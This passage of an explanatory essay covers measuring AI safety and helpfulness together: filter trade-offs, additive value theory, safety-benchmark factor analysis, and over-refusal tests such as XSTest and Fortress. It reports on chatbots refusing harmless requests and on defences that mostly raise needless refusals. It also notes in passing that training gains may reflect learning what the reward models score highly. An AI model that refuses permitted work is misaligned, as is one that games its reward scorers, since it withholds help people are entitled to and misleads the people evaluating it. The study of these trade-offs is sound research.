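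The same objections apply to AI systems. Loosening a filter gains little if it rarely blocks legitimate requests, just as cancelling a regulation saves nothing if no one follows it. A developer who counts only deaths, or only refusals, will also misjudge the trade-off when the filter prevents other kinds of harm.

### People who choose one thing at a time

It is hard to know what a government could have done with its money, but in an experiment the researchers know exactly what each person could have chosen.

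In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two choices and asked them to look at both before deciding. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 84% took the sure gain in the first choice, 87% took the gamble in the second, and 73% did both.

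That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the gamble succeeds or fails. Only 3% of the students picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one.

The students made the same mistake as the chatbot's two teams. Both gambles carry the same risk, since each has a 25% chance of an outcome $1,000 better than its other outcome. In the first choice, most students gave up $10 of expected winnings to avoid this risk. In the second, most took the gamble, even though its expected loss was the same as the sure loss of $750 and they could have avoided the risk for free.

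Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with real money. With gains and losses of up to £10, 28% of participants chose the dominated combination, and with imaginary amounts a hundred times larger, about 60% did. When participants saw all four combinations with the totals worked out, the share fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the American public. In another of the survey's examples, however, 29% still chose a dominated option after seeing the totals, and the researchers have no explanation.

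Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of these decisions one at a time, although this assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. They also prove that the problem goes well beyond this example. Suppose a woman would give up to $15 of expected money to avoid a coin toss that wins her $100 or nothing, but no more than $5 to avoid one that loses her $100 or nothing. Someone offers to cancel the first toss for $12 of expected money and the second for $8. If she considers the offers separately, she accepts the first and declines the second. Doing the reverse would leave her with the same risk and $4 more.

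An example like this exists for anyone who makes each choice separately, if the amount they would pay to avoid a risk changes with the sums at stake. Under some further assumptions about preferences, even a slight tendency to decide separately is enough for such an example to exist. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice. But the students had both choices on one page and still didn't combine them, and two filter teams that never see each other's numbers would probably find combining their choices harder.

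### Average outcomes and single outcomes

We have assumed so far that a harmful answer does the same damage whenever it occurs, so only the number of harmful answers in each slice matters. For some harms, the pattern in which those answers occur matters too.

Suppose a coding agent gets a safety score and a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 on every job. The user multiplies them, because a finished job that wrecks the database is worthless and so is a safe job that achieves nothing. One agent alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10), while another gets (4, 4) every time.

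| | Average scores | Product of the average scores | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating agent | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Steady agent | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

The alternating agent looks better if the user averages first and then multiplies, even though it never does a job that is both safe and useful.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the two calculations are called *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*. If G is the score vector from one run and u is the *utility function*, the rule that combines the scores, then the first is the utility of the average outcome, u(E[G]), where E is the average over many runs. The second is the average utility of the separate outcomes, E[u(G)].

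A weighted mean gives the same answer whichever step comes first. With equal weights, the alternating agent gets 5 and the steady agent gets 4. The order matters for rules such as the geometric mean, the minimum and soft maximin. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gave an early example like the one above, and noted that no work in its area used average utility, even though that measure seemed to suit many real problems better.

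Whether to use the utility of the average outcome or the average utility of individual outcomes depends on whether good and bad outcomes can balance out for the people affected. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) contrasts a medical patient with someone who regularly travels by car. The driver can accept an occasional bad delay if the journey is usually quick, so the utility of the average makes sense. A patient with severe side effects doesn't benefit from the average patient doing well, so medical treatment calls for average utility. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) considers a reservoir whose controller sometimes opens the gates at random, draining the reservoir and flooding a town. Good results on other days don't help the flooded town.

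A single problem can require more than one calculation. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where three people work with toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, a moderate one can build up over a month, and a small one can do damage over years. For the yearly harm, the company should use each worker's average exposure. For the monthly and daily harms, it should work out the damage from each possible month or day and then average the results.

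These aims can conflict. In the paper's numerical example, the most skilled worker gets a dose of about 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task. That is below 25, around which daily harm rises fastest. But over a 30-day month it adds up to 525, which is above the level of around 400 where monthly harm rises fastest. If the company gives some of those days to the next most skilled worker, that worker gets about 28 units on each of them. Mertens and colleagues report that each calculation led to a different work schedule, and considering all three together led to yet another. They know of no existing method that optimises for several timescales at once.

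Only some of the harms AI systems cause average out across tasks. A company that makes thousands of calls to a model each day can average its costs and delays, since a slow call and a fast one balance out. But a harmless refusal doesn't make up for a poisoned patient. Other harms depend on timing. The hospital staff in the earlier example could catch 100 bad answers a day. If the chatbot gives 100 every day, they catch them all. If it alternates between 50 and 150, the daily average is the same, but 50 bad answers get past the staff every second day.

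### Whether only the allocation reveals a bad trade-off

The experiments on separate choices suggest that evaluators can also find such faults by looking at the totals, without examining the allocation. Tversky and Kahneman's students missed the waste when they saw the parts, but everyone who saw the totals noticed it.

The same is true of the chatbot. If a rival gives four fewer harmful answers and ten more legitimate ones on the same requests, a buyer who knows nothing about the filters can still see that the first chatbot is dominated. The exchange rates are more useful when no such rival exists, perhaps because every developer has made the same mistake. They show that a better total is possible and which filters to change. But someone has to measure the rates first, and it is far from clear that anyone can do this reliably for language models.

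Equal rates also don't show that a system has the right balance between objectives. The developer could equalise the rates at many levels:

| Setting | Harmful answers in medicine | Harmful answers in cybersecurity | Total harmful answers | Legitimate answers compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now (rates of 20 and 2) | 10 | 100 | 110 | – |
| Both rates equal 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | −180 |
| Both rates equal 5 | 40 | 70 | 110 | +270 |
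| Both rates equal 2 | 46 | 100 | 146 | +396 |

If the developer counts only the totals, none of the last three settings is wasteful. Someone who thinks preventing a harmful answer is worth losing ten legitimate ones should choose the first of the three, and someone who thinks it is worth losing only two should choose the last. Tengs makes the same point about life-saving. The $600,000 cut-off suits a country that would pay that much for a year of life, but a country that would pay only $100,000 should use that as its cut-off and spend less.

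An evaluator can't use totals to tell apart two systems with equal totals but different patterns. If a system gives a hospital 100 bad answers a day on average, the evaluator can't tell from that average whether the staff will catch them all. The evaluator needs the daily figures, which neither a rival system's totals nor the exchange rates between slices would provide.

Unequal rates also don't always indicate a mistake. All three settings with equal rates at least triple the number of harmful medical answers. If the hospital has promised its patients no more than 10 a month, the medical filter has to stay where it is. But the hospital should know that, with the total held at the current 110 harmful answers, keeping this promise means its users lose 270 legitimate answers a month.

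## Whether the objectives can be separated

All four views start from a list of separate scores. A hospital can set a minimum for safety, weigh safety against helpfulness or plot the two on a graph only if evaluators can score them separately. Whether this works depends on what people want from the system and on how the scores of real systems correlate.

One objective is *preferentially independent* of another if people rank its levels in the same order at every level of the other. For example, a buyer might prefer 90% helpfulness to 80% however safe the system is. Two scores are *statistically independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other.

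Either kind of independence can hold without the other. In the running example, the safer systems are mostly less helpful (the correlation is −0.94), but a buyer who uses a weighted mean still wants more helpfulness at any level of safety. Conversely, even if models' truthfulness were unrelated to how often they refuse, people would still have to consider truthfulness and danger together, because an accurate recipe for a nerve agent is worse than a wrong one.

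### When values add up

The simplest way to value a system with several objectives is to value each objective separately and add up the results. For safety S, helpfulness H and cost C, this gives

v(S, H, C) = v₁(S) + v₂(H) + v₃(C).

A weighted mean is a special case of the general form, which also allows the relationship between an objective's score and its value to be curved. For example, the first few points of safety may matter more than the last few.

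Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, studied when preferences fit this additive form, and analysts often cite the version of his result in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that with three or more objectives, an additive value function exists exactly when the objectives are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that for any group of objectives, people's ranking of combinations within the group doesn't depend on the levels of the objectives outside it.

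The theorem has some technical conditions: the buyer must be able to rank all combinations consistently, at least three objectives must matter, and tiny changes in a score mustn't cause sudden jumps in value. Lexicographic ordering passes the independence test but fails the last condition, so no sum can represent it when scores can take any value. The usual proofs also assume that a small change in any objective can exactly make up for a change in another. This isn't true of an objective with only a few levels, such as OpenAI's risk categories. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that only some of the objectives need this property, but at least three do if independence is the only other assumption.

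Mutual independence requires more than preferring higher helpfulness and lower cost at every level of safety. Suppose the hospital has those preferences, and at 98% safety it would pay ten cents more per task to raise helpfulness from 80% to 90%. At 80% safety, it wouldn't pay that for the same improvement, because nurses have to check every answer, which uses up most of the time saved. No additive function fits these preferences. The safety term v₁(S) is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out, so under an additive function the hospital would pay at both levels of safety or at neither.

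With only two objectives, there is no third whose level could change the exchange rate between them, so the theorem needs a different condition. Suppose systems are scored as (safety, helpfulness), and the hospital is indifferent between (80, 90) and (90, 75), and also between (90, 97) and (96, 90). If it values a system by adding a value for safety to a value for helpfulness, each indifference gives an equation, and adding the two equations shows that it must also be indifferent between (80, 97) and (96, 75). A hospital that always wants more of both objectives could still fail this condition.

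Even when an additive function exists, adding up ordinary scores can give the wrong ranking. The user from the previous section, who multiplies a coding agent's safety and helpfulness scores, has preferences with an additive form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. But if an evaluator asks the user to rate each objective from 0 to 10 and adds the ratings, an agent rated (9, 3) gets 12 points and one rated (5, 6) gets 11, even though the user prefers the second agent because its product is 30 and the first agent's is 27.

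Smith and Dyer give a medical example in which the value of a life is health multiplied by the square root of its length and by a function of income spent. A person asked to name the midpoint between health scores of 0.2 and 1 would naturally choose 0.6, but in the correct additive function it is about 0.45. Smith and Dyer therefore recommend that analysts check whether trade-offs between two objectives depend on the others, and also whether the benefit of improving one objective depends on the others. For the coding agent's user, the benefit does depend on the other objective, since a point of helpfulness adds 9 when safety is 9 but only 2 when safety is 2.

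### Detail in safe and dangerous answers

Even within a single answer, objectives can fail the simplest test of independence, which is that the better level of one doesn't depend on the level of another. A detailed answer is better than a vague one if the question is how to clean a wound, but worse if the question is how to make chlorine gas in a hospital ward. If the value of an answer were f(detail) + g(danger), f would have to be higher for the detailed answer in the first case and lower in the second, which is impossible because f depends only on detail. An evaluator who counts detail as helpfulness therefore has to know whether the answer is safe before valuing the detail.

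The running example avoids this problem by measuring helpfulness only on harmless requests and safety only on harmful ones, so more of each is always better. Smith and Dyer mention the same general remedy of redefining the objectives until the independence conditions hold. But someone now has to sort the requests into harmful and harmless, and the right category may depend on who is asking.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a central difficulty for AI systems that give advice or act for people is working out which objectives apply. Privacy, for example, may be decisive in one situation and irrelevant in another. The system also has to work out which of the applicable objectives allow no trade-off before it can trade the others off against each other.

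Suppose a chatbot can either reveal a patient's test results or withhold them. Revealing them scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for privacy, while withholding them scores 2 and 10. The chatbot should reveal the results to the patient but not to the patient's employer. If the scores are the same whoever is asking, any weighted sum ranks the two answers in the same order in both cases, so it must get one wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove this for weighted sums, but the same reasoning applies to any formula that uses only the two scores.

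They accept that a better score would solve the problem. If the privacy score took account of who was asking, revealing the results to the patient would score 10, and a weighted sum could get both cases right. So the proof shows that evaluators may have left something out of the scores, though not what they left out. It isn't an objection to adding scores up.

Zhou and colleagues also define when a single metric is good enough. Its ranking of possible answers must agree closely with human or institutional judgement, and choosing the highest-scoring answer must rarely break a rule that applies. Neither result may get much worse under stress tests such as adversarial prompts. A hospital could use this definition to test a scoring rule, but it would have to decide how much disagreement to allow and collect enough human judgements to measure it.

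### What eight safety tests measure

Evaluators can study statistical independence directly by testing many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Most of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common falsehoods, and OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful.

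*Item response theory* is a method from the design of human exams. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, and estimates the probability that model m passes prompt j as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. "Ability" means only what the benchmark rewards, so on OR-Bench-Hard a model with higher ability is one that answers more harmless requests.

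Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. If safety were a single trait, one factor should have explained most of the differences between models. It explained 47% and fit badly, with an error of 0.32 on a measure where a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

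| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusals of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Al Hasan and Biswas had found almost no such relationship among 21 models. One likely reason is that several of their models gave almost no unsafe answers, which left little variation to explain.

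Because the two objectives are negatively correlated across models, a buyer who sees only a high refusal score should expect a model that also refuses more harmless requests. The correlation doesn't prove that every developer has to do worse on one objective to improve on the other. D's developer, for example, could improve on both by copying B.

The correlation between the truthfulness and refusal factors was only 0.01, so an evaluator can't use a refusal test to estimate truthfulness, or the reverse. Individual benchmarks are less clearly separated. AHB, which tests whether models still refuse after changes in style, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. "Truthfulness" is also a loose name for the factor that TruthfulQA shares with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

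The number of factors is uncertain too. An analysis of the individual prompts supported two factors on one criterion and at least three on another, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude firmly only that there are at least two. The three groups also differ in how their benchmarks were graded. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a program that looks for set phrases graded both in the contextual harm group, and a trained classifier and an automatic similarity score graded the two in the truthfulness group. Some of the separation between the groups may therefore come from the grading methods.

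Making a combined score more coherent can make it less useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in the usual way, and found that 25 well-chosen prompts reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the correlation rose to 0.96, because all three parts now measured how strict a model is. But the reversed average rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so a hospital that chose the highest score would get a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. The usual average mixes two opposed tendencies because buyers want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

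The factors can be reported separately using far fewer prompts. Three short tests of 25 prompts each, together under 2% of the original prompts, reproduced the rankings on refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 respectively.

### Several behaviours in one safety score

Even a single benchmark score may combine things that evaluators should keep separate. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Three of its four relevant datasets were too easy, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

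The audit covered 81 AI models and 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that put the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that asked for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results. The best statistical model with one ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A statistical model with separate abilities for the three kinds of prompt reached about 77%, and splitting the prompts into seven subjects was hardly any better.

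Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Abilities on direct requests and on longer scenarios correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at 0.451 and 0.603 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with refusing to help an attacker. A model that refused 80% of the dangerous requests and 20% of the copyright ones would score about 65% overall, as would one that refused 60% and 80%, but a hospital worried about poisoning should prefer the first.

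Without the copyright prompts, the case for separate abilities is much weaker. A two-ability model still predicted the hidden results better than a one-ability model in all five trials, but only by about one percentage point on the same measure. Stewart and colleagues don't consider this enough to establish two distinct traits. The one-ability model they used had also done worse on the full set than an even simpler model, so the comparison may have favored the two-ability model.

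The combined score also affected comparisons between developers. Pass rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability differed on 13 prompts by more than chance would explain. Matching models on ability within each kind of prompt left only one such difference. The combined score may have created the others, though matching within each kind can also hide real differences between developers. The results come from two AI judges and count only perfect scores as passes, so different grading could change them.

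### Predicting conflict in training

A developer also needs to know whether training a model for one objective will worsen its performance on another. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried to predict this before training, using two measurements that take little compute. The first is the *conflict rate*, which is how often two objectives favour different answers in the training data. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers from the starting model, which has so far only learned to imitate the more helpful answers in the data.

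Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with each of several other objectives and trained models with different weights on the two. The first five rows below use HelpSteer, a dataset rated by humans, and the last three use UltraFeedback, which was rated by GPT-4.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
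| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | One |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Following instructions | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictions worked well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, so a developer wouldn't need to choose between them. The objective of giving shorter answers had by far the highest conflict rate, and the models became either briefer or more helpful, but not both. This conflict would not have been visible from the correlation alone, which was slightly positive.

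The predictions failed on UltraFeedback. The correlations were high, but training made the second objective worse at every weight. Many of the trained models wrote very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers with limits on repetition, the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions much better. The apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness may have come largely from the way the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez can't be sure, because the new answers also had different content and the same automatic grader scored them.

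Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once and used small models that are now obsolete, so a developer should treat the two measurements as a warning sign and still test the trained model. They also didn't test the predictions on safety. In a separate experiment, the models became more helpful and less harmless as the weight on helpfulness rose, but the researchers didn't check whether either measurement would have predicted this.

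### Which pairs can be judged apart

Evaluators can score two objectives separately if the value of one doesn't depend on the other. But if the objectives still conflict in scoring or training, a developer who improves one has to check the other.

| Pair | Can people value them separately? | What the evidence shows | How to judge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness on harmless requests | Usually | They improved together in training on human ratings | Separately, with little risk of a hidden conflict |
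| Truthfulness and refusal strictness | On harmless requests | Almost no correlation between the factors | With a separate test for each |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Usually, if each has its own set of requests | Strong negative correlation across models | With separate scores, read together |
| Detail and danger in one answer | No | More detail helps in a safe answer and harms in a dangerous one | By grading the whole answer |
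| Helpfulness and privacy | Only within one kind of situation | Who is asking can reverse the right choice | Separately for each kind of situation |

Safety and helpfulness therefore appear twice in the table, with different conclusions. A hospital can use one set of requests to test whether an AI system refuses to help poisoners and another to test how well it answers patients. But when a nurse asks about a lethal dose, the same answer has to be both safe and useful, and the hospital can't judge it by adding scores from those separate tests.

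## Whether separate scores hide the price of an improvement

When a supplier announces that its chatbot now refuses 98% of harmful requests, up from 90%, the hospital still doesn't know whether the chatbot has become less helpful. Critics of separate standards think this is the main problem with them. A program can get full marks on a safety test by refusing every request, or on a helpfulness test by refusing none.

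*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests, has a formula that gives neither program any credit:

refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1.

Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives zero both for a program that refuses everything (0 + 1 − 1) and for one that refuses nothing (1 + 0 − 1). A program that refuses 30% of all requests at random also gets zero. In the running example, B gets 0.80 and A gets 0.68. But this measure is just the equally weighted mean on a different scale, and calculating it requires running both tests.

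### Tests for needless refusals

Early safety training made some chatbots refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a thread in a Python program, because they contained alarming words. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, to test for this. OR-Bench, which followed in 2024, uses automatically generated prompts and so has many more than people could write by hand.

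Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the test as saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to separate them. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), six models all scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, but they ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, the test of harmful requests. Grok-4 had the lowest HarmBench score and GPT-5 the highest, yet both got 0.97 on XSTest. Either GPT-5's extra caution made it refuse almost no additional safe requests, or XSTest was too easy to show the difference.

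Safety tests and over-refusal tests also tend to cover different subjects. A model that refuses every question about chemistry might do well on a safety test about chemical weapons and lose no points on an over-refusal test about violence and fraud.

### Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one

Scale AI's Fortress addresses this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the harmful prompts by trying tricks on models from several developers. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. One is a request for a lab protocol for a nerve agent, and its counterpart is identical except that it names aspirin instead. A model that reacts only to the phrase "lab protocol" will treat both prompts the same way and get one of them wrong.

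For each harmful prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives specific quantities of ingredients. Three AI judges answer each question, and the majority decides. The model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Scale AI reports that the automated grading agreed with human graders about 89% of the time.

The over-refusal score is simpler. It is the percentage of harmless prompts that got a refusal, as judged by one small model. A vague or useless answer therefore counts the same as a good one.

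The table shows some of the results Scale AI published in September 2025. Lower is better in both columns. These models are old, but few newer ones have both scores.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45 |
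| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Scale AI ranks models by risk, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared first place with o3 even though it refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. Its risk score is 3 points lower than o3's, but its over-refusal score is almost 14 points higher. Llama 3.1 70B's risk score is 30 points lower than DeepSeek R1's, and its over-refusal score is only 0.6 points higher. For 18 of the 26 models with both scores, another model is at least as good on both and better on at least one, so most were not at a point where improving safety required giving up helpfulness.

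Risk scores have kept falling. The best one on Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, was 5.78 in October 2026, down from 8.24 a year earlier. But Scale AI's table of over-refusal scores still covers only the 26 older models, while the accompanying chart of risk scores has 57 entries. Readers therefore can't tell whether the newer models' lower risk scores came with more over-refusal.

Averaging each half of the test separately also loses some information about the pairs. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean adaptation, describes a well-calibrated model as one that refuses the harmful prompt and answers its counterpart. If a model handles 90% of each half correctly, it could get both prompts right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of pairs. Evaluators could also count the pairs in which the model refuses both prompts to see which topics it avoids altogether.

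### Moving along a frontier or moving it outward

Suppose the hospital has both scores for the supplier's old version, B, and its new version, A. A scores eight points higher on safety and 20 points lower on helpfulness. The supplier may only have tightened a filter, which moves the system along its existing frontier. Or it may have made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which moves the frontier outward and lets the hospital get more safety at the same level of helpfulness.

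In the invented filter example, B can also reach 98% safety, but its helpfulness then falls to 67.6%, compared with 70% for A. The 20-point loss in helpfulness therefore combines a 22.4-point loss from moving along B's curve to a stricter setting with a 2.4-point gain from A's better curve. A is a slight improvement on B, but nearly all of the change the hospital's staff would notice comes from the stricter setting.

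The hospital couldn't have worked this out from the two versions' default scores, so someone had to run B at 98% safety. If A had beaten B on both objectives, the extra test would have been unnecessary, because tightening or loosening a filter on a downward-sloping curve always makes one score worse.

Anthropic's models in the Fortress table seem to have moved in both ways. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell by 17 points but the risk score rose by 25. A test of harmless requests alone would have shown only a large improvement. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 looks much more like a frontier moving outward, because the risk score fell by almost 14 points while over-refusal rose by about six requests in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

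In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether letting a model reason before it answers brings the second kind of improvement. They gave four small reasoning models with downloadable weights the same 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they collected 32 answers from each model with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority decisions.

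Turning thinking on left between 70% and 97% of the decisions unchanged, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the four tended to comply more with both, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both. So thinking mostly moved the models along the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues also found that whether a model would refuse was usually decided very early. A simple classifier could predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Several defences meant to make models deliberate about safety mainly made them refuse more often, even when requests were harmless, so a developer who tested such a defence only on harmful prompts would think it had worked.

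### Training for one goal and measuring the other

Training a model for one objective and then measuring another can show more directly how much improving the first worsens the second. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* with Mistral-7B, a small model that is now obsolete. They trained one copy only to be helpful, another only to be harmless, and several more to be both. The scores below come from two reward models, one trained to predict human judgements of helpfulness and the other of harmlessness. Higher scores are better.

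| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48 |
| Both, Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35 |
| Both, MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64 |
| Both, GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82 |

The model trained only for harmlessness gave harmless answers 99.48% of the time because it refused most prompts. Its helpfulness fell by 9.54 points. The model trained only for helpfulness gained 7.19 points of helpfulness and lost 13.55 of harmlessness. Someone who saw only the score each model was trained for would think both had improved.

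GAPO, the method that the paper proposes, raised both scores. It builds on an older method, MGDA, which works with *gradients*. The gradient of a score is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise that score fastest. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0), and the harmlessness gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). A step along the first raises helpfulness but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 0.6. MGDA looks for the shortest vector of the form

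α(1, 0) + (1 − α)(−0.6, 0.8), with α between 0 and 1.

Here α is 1/2 and the vector is (0.2, 0.4). A small step in that direction raises each score at a rate of 0.2.

If the harmlessness gradient were (−1, 0), the shortest vector would have zero length, and any small step that raised one score would lower the other. GAPO also rescales the gradients, so that an objective with more room for improvement gains faster.

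Safe RLHF keeps average harm below a limit but gives no credit for reducing harm further. It barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit, so the training soon gave harmlessness very little weight.

The joint methods didn't always give up much on either goal. On a second set of prompts, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness, well above the 9.44 of the model trained only for helpfulness. But a method can also improve the frontier for some weightings of the goals and not for others. When Li and colleagues trained models with different weights on the two goals, their method usually beat a weighted sum of rewards if the weights were fairly even, and did slightly worse if one goal had most of the weight.

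The reward models that scored the results had also guided the training, so some of the gains may come from learning what those models score highly. As a check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers with the starting model's. The version of GAPO in the table still did well on both goals, but another version, which the reward models had rated almost as highly, did much worse.

### Safe completions

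OpenAI's safe-completion training is an attempt to move the frontier outward in commercial models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in training models either to comply fully or to refuse. OpenAI's o3 model gave the complete calculation when asked in neutral engineering terms how to ignite a firework from a distance, but refused when asked more bluntly for the same information. GPT-5, which had the new training, declined to give the numbers but offered safety standards, a supplier checklist and other general help.

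The training gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards their product:

r = h × s.

A dangerous answer with s = 0 scores zero, however useful it is. A flat refusal is safe but scores low. A refusal that offers good alternatives scores higher, because h counts indirect help as well as doing what the user asked.

OpenAI describes this as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the safety score s by the helpfulness score h doesn't strictly enforce those constraints. An answer with a minor violation might have s = 0.8 and h = 1, for a reward of 0.8, while a fully safe answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.6. Training would favour the first answer, so greater helpfulness can make up for a small loss of safety.

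Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training they received. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers collected four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An AI grader marked each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

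In the controlled pair, the new training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which could come from someone with good or bad intentions. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and was also more helpful.

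On these metrics, the frontier moved outward, but the largest gain depends partly on how helpfulness is defined. The scale gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, and the training rewarded much the same things. Someone who asks how to hurt a neighbour and gets advice on managing anger may not find it more helpful than a refusal.

Rating helpfulness only on safe answers can also raise a model's helpfulness score when the model becomes less safe. Suppose a model gives full, safe answers to 60 of 100 requests, scoring 4 each, and refuses the other 40, scoring 1 each. Its average is 2.8. If it then gives dangerous answers to 20 of the requests it used to refuse, those 20 drop out of the average, which rises to 3.25 although none of the safe answers got better. This probably didn't matter much in the controlled pair, where safety was similar or higher after the new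 training, but nobody should quote the helpfulness score without the safety score.

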